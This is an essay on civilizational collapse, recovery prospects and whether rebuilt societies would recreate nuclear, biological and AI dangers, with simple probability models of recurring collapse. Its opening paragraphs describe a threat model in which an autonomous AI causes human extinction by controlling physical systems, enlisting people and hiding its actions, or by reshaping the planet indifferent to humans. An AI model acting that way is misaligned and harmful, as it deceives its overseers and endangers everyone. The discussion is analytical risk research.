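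Vermeer and his colleagues think an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to enlist people and hide its actions from others, and the ability to carry on without human support. The objective seems unnecessary. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for some other purpose and is indifferent to whether humans survive. If it made the whole planet uninhabitable, it wouldn't have to search for anyone.

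An AI's ability to carry on alone also affects what would follow human extinction. To outlast the last people, an AI would have to keep its power plants and machines working without human help, and a system that could do this indefinitely would be a working successor. Extinction by an autonomous AI is therefore much more likely than extinction by disease to be terminal without being final. But extinction involving AI could still be final. People might use AI to design a plague that killed them all, and the computers would stop soon after the power did. Or the machines might run for decades and then fail because they couldn't make new chips, so final extinction would only be delayed.

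Even if the machines lasted and grew ever more capable, a planet of paperclip factories with nobody to experience anything would hardly be a "meaningful" continuation of humanity, and it should be classed as extinction.

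## Judging whether humanity would recover from a global collapse

The kind of future that follows a global collapse depends on whether the survivors rebuild. If their descendants never regain industry, humanity either stays at a very low plateau or goes extinct when a later hazard strikes a small and poorly equipped population.

### Local and global collapse

Bostrom thinks a global collapse could come from a new kind of threat, such as nuclear war, or from regions' growing dependence on one another. All past collapses were local, so there is no historical example of recovery from a global one, where nobody outside could help.

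The most encouraging recoveries from past disasters had a lot of outside help. A Happier World, a video series, describes several cases in its summary of the collapse chapter in William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of its buildings. Within days a bank had reopened and some trains were running, and within a decade the population had returned to its old level. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan. The Black Death is a better comparison, since it killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and did little to hold back Europe's technology or economy. But it killed only about a tenth of the world's population, and no disaster in history has killed more than 20%. Rome is the discouraging case, because the city took some 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population even though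 it had neighbors throughout.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established level of social and political complexity (Roman, *Theories and Models*). He attributes it to diminishing returns. A society that needs more food or energy adds officials, roads, armies or colonies to get it. The early additions bring large benefits, later ones bring less, and a society that can't cut back when the upkeep becomes too heavy eventually collapses. Tainter doesn't think a modern country can escape by choosing to slow down, because, as Butterick explains in *The collapse of complex societies*, a rival could then dominate it. His theory is mildly encouraging about recovery, because a collapse clears away the burdensome bureaucracy and survivors start again at the point where new organization brings large benefits. But the coal already mined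 would still be gone, so the returns on mining could be poor from the start.

Jared Diamond puts more weight on the environment. The causes he gives for past collapses include deforestation, ruined soil, mismanaged water, overhunting, overfishing, introduced species and population growth. For modern societies he adds climate change, toxic chemicals, energy shortages and full human use of the Earth's photosynthetic capacity. He also warns of "creeping normalcy", in which people accept a slow decline that they would have fought had it been sudden. If Diamond is right, recovery depends heavily on how long the damage outlasts the society that caused it. Forests can grow back within a few lifetimes, but the climate may take far longer to recover.

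### Survivors and food

Luisa Rodriguez, who studied collapse with funding from the Forethought Foundation, thinks extinction within about a generation is "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives. She still finds it "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000 people amid widespread ruins and a nuclear winter. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. These are personal judgments, and parts of them rest on only a few hours of research.

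Very small groups have founded large populations. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite evidence that bands of perhaps 70 people first settled the Americas and Polynesia. But those settlers had skills for living off the land that most people today lack. The more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in a region where Inuit had hunted for millennia.

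Rodriguez replies that between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, so tens of millions who can already feed themselves would probably survive a disaster that killed half of humanity. She also searched a best-selling survival handbook for the facts that lost explorers had lacked, and found almost all of them. Her point about farmers is stronger, because a starving person who reads how to hunt in the Arctic would have little chance to practice.

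Far more people could live after a collapse if farming survived. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers but as many as 3 billion subsistence farmers. In the models she consulted, a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5–10°C in the Southern. She expects mass starvation but thinks people could still farm in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Elsewhere, survivors would have to live on stored food and fishing until the climate recovered, which she expects to take a decade at most.

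Restarting farming after a longer gap could be much harder. According to the estimate Baum and colleagues use, people have had minds much like ours for 250,000 to 300,000 years but have farmed for only about 10,000. The likely reason is climate. Warm periods between ice ages come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000, and only the present one, which has been unusually stable, produced farming. A population that failed to restart farming before this period ended might have to wait a very long time for another chance.

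However, farming began independently in several regions soon after the climate settled. Rodriguez, in a separate draft on recovery, infers that people develop farming easily when conditions are right. The survivors would also have crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years, and grain grows in every major region of the world. This advantage would be greatest at the start, since some of those crops might die out with nobody to tend them.

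Baum and colleagues expect the easily mined phosphorus used in fertilizer to be largely gone. Rodriguez thinks there is enough for several centuries, and adds that small farms can use crushed bones. She is probably right that phosphorus wouldn't be the obstacle to recovery for a population much smaller than today's.

Climate change is a more serious concern. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), doubts that even extreme warming would lead directly to collapse, because temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics and frozen land in the far north would become usable. When Rodriguez published her draft, more than two years after writing it, she said she had become less optimistic about recovery, mainly because the world might stay too hot for easy farming for hundreds of thousands of years.

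The two discuss different situations. MacAskill relies partly on rich countries' ability to adapt, and survivors of a collapse would have no rich countries to rely on. But they could move toward the poles, and they would need much less land than 8 billion people do. Warming therefore seems more likely to limit where they could farm than to prevent farming altogether.

### Restarting industry without easy fuel

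Farming began independently many times, but industry began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Baum and colleagues point out that the civilizations of China, Greece, India and Rome all had farming, scholarship and large trading networks, yet none of them industrialized. Historians disagree about why industry began in Britain. Robert Allen emphasizes expensive labor and cheap energy, which made machines worth inventing, while Joel Mokyr emphasizes the Enlightenment and the scientific revolution. If industry requires many such conditions at once, survivors of a collapse might wait tens of thousands of years for them. But Rodriguez says a single origin is weak evidence that industrialization is rare, because industry spread too fast for any other region to develop it independently.

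Survivors would also lack the fuel that Britain had. The argument that this could stop them draws heavily on the work of Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization. He starts from the fact that industry needs a great deal of heat, according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. People can't smelt metal or make glass or concrete without that heat, most of which comes from coal, oil and gas.

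Early industrialists could start with fuel deposits near the surface and use the machines they built to reach deeper ones. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that people have since used up the easily accessible oil, and the cheapest coal is gone too. Survivors of a collapse might therefore need industrial machines to extract the fuel needed to build such machines. If they found no way around this, humanity could remain agricultural until it went extinct.

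There is still a lot of coal near the surface, though. According to Rodriguez, one American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain in 1850. Modern miners use huge machines, so survivors with shovels couldn't match that output, and they would have to live near the coal or find a way to transport it. A Happier World warns that accessible coal is disappearing rapidly, and that the 80 million people left after a catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would struggle badly to industrialize without it.

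Charcoal is the obvious substitute for coal, since it burns hotter and the trees grow back. Making it takes a lot of forest, but a world that had lost most of its people would have plenty. Mirrors can also produce heat by concentrating sunlight, but Dartnell, quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, says that they can't easily reach the temperatures of a blast furnace and concludes that people would still have to burn something.

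Electricity is easier to get. Rodriguez describes a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator, which produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours in a year. By her figures, the average European uses about 40,000, so each windmill would support roughly one European's way of life, though its power would do much more good in a workshop. Hydropower could provide far more, and Baum and colleagues consider it a promising source, but the high energy return they cite is based on modern conditions.

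Metal may be the smallest problem. The best ores are gone, but much of the metal is already refined and concentrated in cities and landfills. Rodriguez mentions a machinist in the 1980s who built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap.

Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without fossil fuels may be possible but would be extremely difficult. Substitutes for fossil fuels make a slower and smaller industry more likely than none. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect each successive civilization to be smaller than the last, mainly for lack of fuel. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated repeated collapse. The results depended most on how fast resources were depleted and what share of them was restored after a collapse, but the team assumed these values rather than measuring them.

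### Keeping the knowledge

Survivors could relearn science from books rather than rediscover it from nothing. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare, and books there could last for centuries.

Using what the books contain is harder. By Rodriguez's account, people mostly lost the Roman ability to build in concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. The inhabitants of one of the Torres Islands, in the Pacific, forgot how to make seaworthy canoes and were trapped there for generations. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills, because most pupils end up worse than their teachers and a small group has few who end up better. Survivors of a modern collapse would have an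 advantage over the Romans and the islanders in having thousands of copies of printed manuals, though manuals leave out much of what a surgeon or toolmaker knows.

After the Second World War, Harvard's president, James Conant, asked its chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about burying microfilm copies of the record of civilization at sites around the United States. Metcalf drew up a rough plan to copy 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan because they feared causing a panic and thought that enough university libraries would survive anyway.

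A lack of archives may not be the main obstacle to recovery. An AI-written abstract of Ladish's *Update on civilizational collapse research* (2020) ranks archives below state-led recovery efforts, since individuals lack the necessary resources and infrastructure. This is plausible, because people who have to spend all day growing food would have little time to use a library.

### How far to trust the estimates

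In a draft, Rodriguez estimates a 97% to 99.99% chance that humanity would regain a technological civilization. She assumes the worst plausible starting point, in which survivors have lost both industry and farming, and asks whether they would recover before a natural disaster killed them all.

A simple formula nearly reproduces her figures. If recovery takes T years on average, the yearly chance of extinction is μ, and the odds of each stay constant over time, the chance that humanity recovers before going extinct is 1/(1 + μT). Her headline range uses an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year, the upper bound that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long the genus Homo has survived. At that rate, an average recovery time of 30,000 years, close to her slowest guess, gives a 97% chance of recovery. With their most cautious upper bound, 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance falls to 32%,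 which is also the lowest figure for that guess in her table.

The waiting times are even less certain. Rodriguez assumes that survivors would industrialize 3 to 90 times faster than humanity did the first time, a range she gets by combining five factors. She calls the largest factor, a speedup of 5 to 10 times from surviving institutions and values, very speculative. Without it, the range drops to about 0.5 to 9 times the original speed, so recovery could take longer than industrialization did the first time. Her pessimistic baseline of 90,000 years would then rise to about 165,000, and the chance of recovery would fall to 84% even at the lower extinction rate.

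The calculation also assumes that survivors will eventually recover unless they die out first, so it excludes any permanent obstacle to recovery. Baum and colleagues allow for one. They tentatively judge that a farming population that had lost industry would be about as likely to regain it as not, because Britain may have been lucky to develop industry and the climate may leave only a few thousand years in which to do so again.

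Their estimate seems too low, since the survivors would know that industry is possible and would have its ruins to copy. But a figure above 95% is hard to defend when there has been only one industrial revolution to reason from. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, gives no number in his short summary of it. He thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out, and he worries more about which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world.

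### What AI might change

The effects of AI on recovery are conjecture, supported at best by analogy with older technologies. People can already download some language models and run them on their own computers. A survivor with such a model and a little electricity could describe a failing crop or a cracked boiler and get advice about that particular problem, which no book can offer. People might also use the model to learn skills that nobody has written down. But its answers could be dangerously wrong, with no expert left to catch the mistakes.

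Computers wear out much sooner than books in a dry library, and making new chips requires a large part of modern industry. A stored AI model would therefore help most in the first few decades after a collapse, and one of its best uses might be to write manuals that people could copy onto paper. Researchers could test some of this now by giving two groups of beginners the same scrap, one with a shelf of books and the other with an offline model, and seeing which group gets a generator running first.

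AI could also make a collapse deeper. If hospitals, farms and power companies came to depend on models in distant data centers, they could lose access to all of those models when the power or the network failed, and their staff might no longer know how to do the work themselves. The loss of Roman concrete and the Torres Islanders' canoes is evidence that people can lose skills completely, but we can't infer from it how quickly AI would erode skills, or which ones.

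The loss of farming skills would matter most. Much of Rodriguez's optimism about survival rests on the world's subsistence farmers, who are mostly very poor. If AI made the world rich enough for them to stop farming, their lives would probably be much better, but far fewer people would know how to live without the rest of civilization.

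## Judging whether a rebuilt civilization would recreate the same dangers

A civilization that recovers from a collapse might later destroy itself with the same technology. A comment on *Fruit picking as an existential risk*, an essay about what later civilizations might lack, separates the chance of recovering from the chance of flourishing afterwards. Scarce coal mainly affects the chance of recovering. The chance of flourishing depends more on which dangerous technologies the survivors' descendants reinvent and how they handle them.

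### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

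Bostrom illustrates this with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and some glass had been enough. Some people would then blow up cities, and in his more pessimistic version society falls apart until nobody can build the bomb. But the survivors would remember the method, and their descendants could use it as soon as they could make sheet glass and electric generators again. Even if everyone forgot it, physicists would eventually rediscover it, so the collapse would only suspend the danger.

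Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in this condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to get states to cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, with a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", willing to destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too.

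Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade. Many such disasters would fall well short of a global collapse, so someone can accept the hypothesis and still doubt that civilization would keep collapsing. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

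He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and some would return after a collapse more readily than others. In the first, a weapon is so cheap that small groups could cause mass destruction. In the second, states could gain a decisive advantage by striking first. Both problems come from physics and human conflict, so a rebuilt civilization could face them again. The third arises when millions of people each do a little harm for their own benefit, as with greenhouse gas emissions. Emissions would probably be a milder problem the second time, because much of the easily extracted fossil fuel is gone. The fourth is a hidden risk of accident, which would surprise people much less if they knew it had caused the earlier collapse.

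Bostrom doubts that halting technology in general or changing people's motives would offer much protection. He sees more promise in extremely effective policing and strong global governance, though he says almost nothing about their drawbacks. Survivors of a collapse would start with weak governments and no global governance, so they would be deep in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

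### Why the same inventions might return

A rebuilt civilization would face the same laws of physics and have many of the same human needs. People who want electricity have a reason to study the atom, and people who want vaccines have to learn how to grow and alter viruses. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might come at another time, or invention might proceed only slowly. Under his technological completion conjecture, this would only delay the important inventions.

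Some historical evidence suggests that a rebuilt civilization would recreate the same dangers. Europe and China invented printing independently, and the Maya matched many achievements of civilizations they had never met, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) reports the historian David Christian's view that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific had little contact but developed along similar paths at different speeds. He thinks a species that can pass on a lot of knowledge was essentially bound to learn to use fossil fuels, though he warned that historians often distrust such claims. The same paper reports that Mokyr disagrees and thinks other countries would never have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors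 without Europe's scientific culture.

The evidence for reinvention is much better for farming and cities than for modern weapons, which people have invented only within one connected scientific community. Bostrom says the Soviet Union would have had an atomic bomb within another year or two even without its spies. But Soviet physicists had learned much of the same physics as the Americans, so this shows only that the last steps follow quickly once the groundwork exists. Still, Mokyr's objection is weaker for a rebuilt civilization than for a fresh start, because survivors could learn some of the results of European science from books.

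Rivalry between states would also push people back toward the same weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay traces every nuclear program it lists to an international conflict. The Second World War led to the American and German programs, the Cold War to several more, and later conflicts to those of India, Pakistan and Israel. The essay concludes that conflict compels states to adopt technology, which makes technology more inevitable than democracy. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so rivalry doesn't lead every country to build them, but a few nuclear states are enough to recreate the danger.

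### Whether survivors would be more careful

*AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* raises the question of whether the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made a later nuclear war less likely. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, which is consistent with the memory having made leaders more reluctant to use one. But the memory didn't stop the superpowers from building 70,000 warheads.

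The lessons of a disaster may also be narrow. The GiveWell post notes that people often cite the 1918 flu when calling for better protection against pandemics, but that it has taught people little about nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann suggested in a comment that a catastrophe caused by poor cooperation might teach people to cooperate in general. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the post, replied that failures of cooperation had probably contributed to many terrible wars, yet those wars had done little to help with climate change. Beckstead's examples are more convincing, though none of those wars came close to ending civilization.

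Memory of the collapse would also fade. Hiroshima is still within living memory, but if rebuilding took a thousand years, the collapse would be as remote as the Viking age is to us. Archives could preserve a warning for that long, but its writer would face the same dilemma as Szilard. He couldn't easily persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining what he feared, and explaining it would spread the idea. A warning might have to be precise to convince anyone, but a precise one could tell readers what to build. Baum and colleagues suggest that survivors might blame industry and reject it, but a community that did so would be vulnerable to any neighbor that industrialized.

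Scarcer fuel would probably slow growth and give people more time to prepare. Whether this made them safer would depend on the source of the risk. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, spreading inventions over more years does no harm, and the extra time may help. But if a weapon poses a risk every year that people live with it, slow progress is dangerous because it prolongs their exposure. Suppose a ruinous nuclear war has a 0.5% chance each year until better technology or government ends the danger. The total risk is 39% if that takes 100 years and 78% if it takes 300.

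GiveWell also doubts that people can do much to prepare for a technology like advanced AI decades ahead, because they don't yet know what preparation it will require. Mindermann answers that institutions might improve in the meantime. Colin Rust, another commenter, mentions the Black Death, which made labor scarce in Western Europe, so wages rose and serfdom declined. That catastrophe did improve a society, but the survivors had working towns, farms and governments, which people might not have after a global collapse.

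### How a second attempt could go worse

The GiveWell post warns that the survivors of one catastrophe might go a long time without being able to make scientific progress, while powerful weapons were still around. They could then kill themselves off with technology they no longer knew how to improve or defend against.

A rebuilt civilization might also have harsher values. The post argues that tolerance, democracy and low levels of violence are recent and poorly understood, so nobody can be confident that they would return. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay finds a reason for optimism in the work of Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They think that inclusive political institutions lead to continuing innovation, while institutions that exploit most of the population can produce growth only when an economy is well behind the technological frontier. But a rebuilt civilization with good libraries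 would spend most of its history catching up with recorded knowledge, so a harsh regime might be able to rebuild nuclear weapons by copying earlier work.

This argument doesn't show that harsh regimes would win, and the outcome would depend partly on who survived. Australia and New Zealand, two of the places most likely to keep farming after a northern nuclear war, are both democracies. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also expect worse values after a catastrophe, but they take the argument from Beckstead, so they add little independent support. They roughly estimate that preventing global catastrophes has about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction, but this estimate depends on the same uncertain judgment about values.

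### Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. A civilization kept small and poor by scarce fuel couldn't afford such a project, so it would take longer to redevelop nuclear weapons.

The main shortcut to rebuilding nuclear weapons would be leftover material. Old warheads would become unreliable as their other parts aged, but plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of 700 million years. Anyone who found a store of weapons-grade metal and knew what it was could skip the hardest step in making a bomb. Survivors might then have nuclear weapons with less industry than the United States had in 1945, and perhaps with a less capable government in charge of them.

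Memory of the collapse would probably help most in preventing nuclear war, especially if a nuclear war had caused it. A few states would hold most of the weapons, so it would matter a lot if their leaders were afraid to use them.

### Engineered pathogens

Biological weapons take far less fuel and money to make than nuclear weapons. In one of Bostrom's hypothetical examples, five semi-skilled people spend a year making a disease that could kill billions from a single release. He thinks that if destroying civilization were that easy, someone would probably do it within a few years.

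Memory of a past collapse would be a weak defense against people who want mass destruction. Bostrom suggests that halving their number might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would require one such person or thousands to devastate civilization. If one is enough, halving a group of a thousand would still leave 500 people who could each do it.

On the other hand, leftover biological weapons would matter less than leftover nuclear bombs, since many stored microbes would die once their freezers lost power. A smaller population with little long-distance travel would also spread disease more slowly. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting everyone buy a machine to make it. A civilization that learned of this proposal from good archives could require this arrangement before anyone built the first machine,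 which would probably be easier than taking machines away from existing owners.

### Advanced AI

Advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so a smaller and slower economy would delay it more than nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Survivors' descendants would probably have to live with those two dangers for a long time before AI could help defend against them. They would also have longer to think about AI, but if it hadn't caused the collapse, they would have only theoretical warnings about it.

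Even if a collapse delayed AI by centuries, the people who eventually built it might work under worse conditions and be less ready than we are. Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry that war or scarcity after a catastrophe could lead to an arms race with irreversible results. The GiveWell post makes a similar point about less capable scientists working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

Some forms of today's AI would survive better than others to help the people rebuilding. After several centuries, old chips would mainly be useful as samples to study under a microscope. Rebuilding the chip industry would probably be the slowest part of the second path, because it needs machines that can print features smaller than most viruses.

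Trained models are also fragile. A model is a very large file of numbers, and a solid-state drive stores it as electric charge, which can leak away within years if the drive has no power. Printing the numbers would be impractical, because a model with a trillion of them, at one byte each, would fill about 400 million pages at 5,000 characters a page, more than Metcalf's whole microfilm archive would have held.

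Papers would survive much better. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is under twenty pages long. Even a single sentence saying to train very large neural networks on enormous amounts of text would help. Researchers spent decades on other approaches before they knew how well this worked. People who knew it from the beginning would need less trial and error and could build advanced AI earlier in their computer age than we did.

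A rebuilt civilization would also need to know how to make AI safe, and much of that knowledge is in the heads of a few researchers. Putz, in an online discussion of this problem, argues that people would try very hard to recover old knowledge and might manage to decipher old hard drives, especially once they were close to building AI themselves. They would certainly have more skill and motivation by then, but they could not restore data that had decayed. An archive that explained how to build AI but not how to control it could be worse than no archive. Printing the main safety research now would be cheap.

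### The chance of safe passage

A simple calculation shows how much these arguments matter overall. Suppose, for illustration, that an industrial era ends in safe passage 45% of the time, in human extinction 5% of the time, and in global collapse 50% of the time. Safe passage means that civilization gets through the dangerous inventions and is no longer at serious risk of destroying itself. Suppose also that people recover from 90% of collapses.

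If every rebuilt era has the same odds, the chance S of eventually reaching safe passage is

S = 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.90 × S

Let S be the chance of eventual success. A civilization has a 45% chance of succeeding in the first era and a 45% chance of collapsing and recovering, after which its chance of success is S again. So S = 0.45 + 0.45 × S, which gives 0.55 × S = 0.45, and S is about 82%.

Now suppose rebuilt eras are more dangerous, with 30% ending in safe passage, 10% in extinction and 60% in collapse. Starting from a rebuilt era, the chance of eventual success is 0.30/(1 − 0.60 × 0.90), or 65.2%. The first era keeps its original odds, so the overall chance is 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.652, or 74%. If survivors instead learn from the disaster, and 70% of rebuilt eras end in safe passage, 3% in extinction and 27% in collapse, the chance from a rebuilt era is 0.70/(1 − 0.27 × 0.90), or 92.5%, and the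 overall chance is 87%.

The overall chance of safe passage differs by only 13 points between the bad and good cases because 55% of histories never reach a rebuilt era. They succeed the first time, go extinct the first time, or collapse and never recover. The recovery rate can matter more than what survivors learn. If it fell from 90% to 50% and every era kept the original odds, the chance of safe passage would fall from 82% to 60%.

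On the same numbers, a collapse lowers the chance of eventual safe passage in all three cases. If the first era avoids collapse, safe passage is nine times as likely as extinction, so the chance is 90%. Just after a collapse, before anyone knows whether people will recover, it is 74% with unchanged odds, 59% with worse odds and 83% with better odds. Someone who thinks our own era is much more likely to end in extinction than these numbers assume could conclude that a collapse would improve the chance, but would have to defend that pessimism first.

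A more serious weakness is that the calculation gives every era the same odds, regardless of how earlier eras ended. Suppose the world is equally likely to be forgiving or harsh. In a forgiving world, each era has an 80% chance of safe passage, 5% of extinction and 15% of collapse. In a harsh world, the figures are 10%, 5% and 85%. The first era's average odds are still 45%, 5% and 50%, but the chance of eventual safe passage falls from 82% to 68%. A collapse would be evidence that the world is harsh, raising the probability of that from 50% to 85%, and the next era would have only about a 20% chance of safe passage.

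## Judging whether collapse and recovery could repeat forever

Even in the last example, where 85% of industrial eras end in collapse and people recover from 90% of collapses, only about 1 in 650,000 histories would still be cycling after 50 eras. The rest would have reached safe passage, gone extinct or failed to recover. However high the risk of collapse, the recurrent collapse family can therefore be permanent only if all three of those outcomes are almost impossible.

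### What the cause of collapse would have to do

An endless cycle would need an unusual cause that brings down every advanced civilization without ever killing everyone. If even one civilization escaped it or found a remedy, the cycle could end. Bostrom concludes that the cycle needs a "carefully calibrated homeostatic mechanism" that keeps civilization between a lower and an upper limit, much as a thermostat does with temperature.

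Most familiar causes of collapse fail at least one of these tests. Nuclear war depends on the decisions of a few leaders, and after enough cycles some civilization would probably disarm or come under a single government. Asteroids strike simple and advanced societies alike, but an advanced society might deflect one, and a large enough asteroid would leave no survivors. A fuel shortage could limit every civilization, but it would be more likely to keep them all small than to make them rise and fall.

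Fragility may be the best candidate for a mechanism that could keep collapse and recovery repeating. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim considers whether a certain type of complexity could make civilization so fragile that the fragility becomes a source of catastrophic risk. A forum's topic page, *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, defines the hypothesis as the claim that fragility keeps rising as technology develops, until a shock big enough for complete collapse becomes almost certain. Such a collapse would naturally stop at subsistence farming, which doesn't depend on power grids or distant chip factories. The mechanism would also need less careful calibration than Bostrom suggests, because the danger would grow as society became more complex and shrink after a collapse.

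But people can reduce fragility by storing spare transformers, growing food in more places and keeping regions able to run on their own. The cycle could be endless only if such measures failed in every civilization that tried them. A civilization might also reach the posthuman condition before it collapsed, because the hypothesis is only that collapse becomes nearly certain if technology develops indefinitely.

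Nobody could keep the cycle going on purpose either, because a global collapse would destroy the institutions meant to bring about the next one. A plateau is different in this respect, since a powerful government might hold it in place for a very long time.

### How quickly the exits must close

Suppose that cycle n, if history gets that far, ends the pattern with probability b_n. It might do so through extinction, through a breakthrough to the posthuman condition or by producing a civilization that never collapses. The probability that cycling never ends is then

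(1 − b₁) × (1 − b₂) × (1 − b₃) × …

As long as every b_n is below one, this product is above zero if and only if the b_n add up to a finite sum. Since 1 − b is never greater than e^(−b), the product is at most e^(−sum), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, there is some cycle after which all the remaining b_n add up to less than one half. A history that gets past that cycle has a better than even chance of going on forever, and the chance of getting past it is above zero because every b_n is below one.

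Bostrom describes the same condition when he says the chance of a breakout would have to converge to zero fast enough. Three made-up cases show how fast that is.

| Chance that cycle n ends the pattern | First three cycles | Still cycling after 50 cycles | Cycling forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.5% | None |
| 1/(n + 1) | 50%, 33%, 25% | 2% | None |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 25%, 11%, 6% | 51% | 50% |

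A constant 10% chance of escaping the pattern in each cycle fits a world where collapse erases earlier progress, so each civilization has the same chance as the one before. The pattern then lasts ten cycles on average, or 20,000 years if each cycle takes 2,000 years. At that length, 50 cycles would fill Bostrom's horizon of 100,000 years.

If the chance of leaving the pattern in the nth cycle is 1/(n + 1), exit becomes less likely with each cycle. This might happen if every civilization leaves poorer mines for its successors, while survivors get better at avoiding extinction. Half of all histories leave the pattern in the first cycle, but one in a thousand continues after 999 cycles. The average number of cycles is infinite, even though every history eventually stops cycling, because a few histories last so long.

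In the last case, the chance of leaving the cycle falls so fast that it is below 1 in 10,000 by the hundredth cycle. Exhausted mines might reduce the chance of reaching posthumanity in this way, but it is hard to see what would do the same to the chance of extinction. Repeated collapses don't make asteroid impacts rarer, for example. Any constant risk of extinction, however small, makes the b_n add up to infinity, and the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years anyway. Strictly speaking, recurrent collapse on Earth therefore can't be permanent.

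It is more useful to ask whether the pattern could last 100,000 years. With 2,000-year cycles, it has an even chance of lasting that long if the total chance of it ending is about 1.4% per cycle. Natural extinction would account for at most 0.2 percentage points of that, based on the ceiling of 1 in 870,000 a year derived earlier from the survival of the genus Homo. Human choices are the bigger obstacle. For the pattern to have that even chance, no more than about one in every hundred civilizations able to ruin themselves could reach posthumanity, settle into a permanent plateau or kill everybody.

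This argument shows that a cycle with an exit will probably end, but not that an exit exists. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all possible worlds have no exit and the other half have a 20% chance of exit per cycle. The average chance of exit in the first cycle is still 10%, but after 50 cycles about half of all histories would still be repeating the pattern, compared with 0.5% if every world had a 10% chance per cycle. Anyone who estimates "10% per cycle" should therefore say whether every civilization faces that chance or whether it is an average over worlds that differ. The case that an exit exists has to rest on Bostrom's argument about the mechanism, which makes a permanent trap implausible but doesn't rule it out.

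This choice can be implicit in a model's structure. *Update an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* gives our own "time of perils", the period when a civilization can wreck itself, different odds from later ones. That is a sensible refinement, but the later periods all share one set of odds. If those odds include any chance of a permanent exit from the cycle, the cycling is bound to end.

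### A simulation that never lets the cycle end

Blanco and colleagues assumed the opposite in their April 2026 simulation, discussed earlier. They took ten scenarios from Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2025), who had imagined Earth's technology 1,000 years from now to help astronomers look for signs of alien technology. Haqq-Misra and colleagues assumed in every scenario that humans had survived, and they didn't claim that any scenario was more probable than another.

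A simulated civilization has a level of technology, T, which starts at 1, and a stock of resources, R. The simulation moves forward one year at a time by these rules:

- While the civilization is active, T rises by a fixed amount r each year and R falls by a fixed amount δ.
- It collapses when R runs out, or when a random disaster strikes, which has a fixed probability h each year.
- A collapse multiplies T by a fraction c_f and sets R to zero. The civilization then lies dormant for r_d years.
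- After that, R returns to a fraction r_f of the original stock, and growth starts again.

The team ran each scenario 200 times over 1,000 years, with small random variations in everything except the growth rate and disaster risk. Its main measure is the duty cycle, the fraction of time a civilization is active. A civilization with a duty cycle of 0.6 is dormant for 400 of the 1,000 years.

| Scenario | Collapses in 1,000 years, on average | Duty cycle |
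|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land (simple tools, subsistence) | 6.6 | 0.38 |
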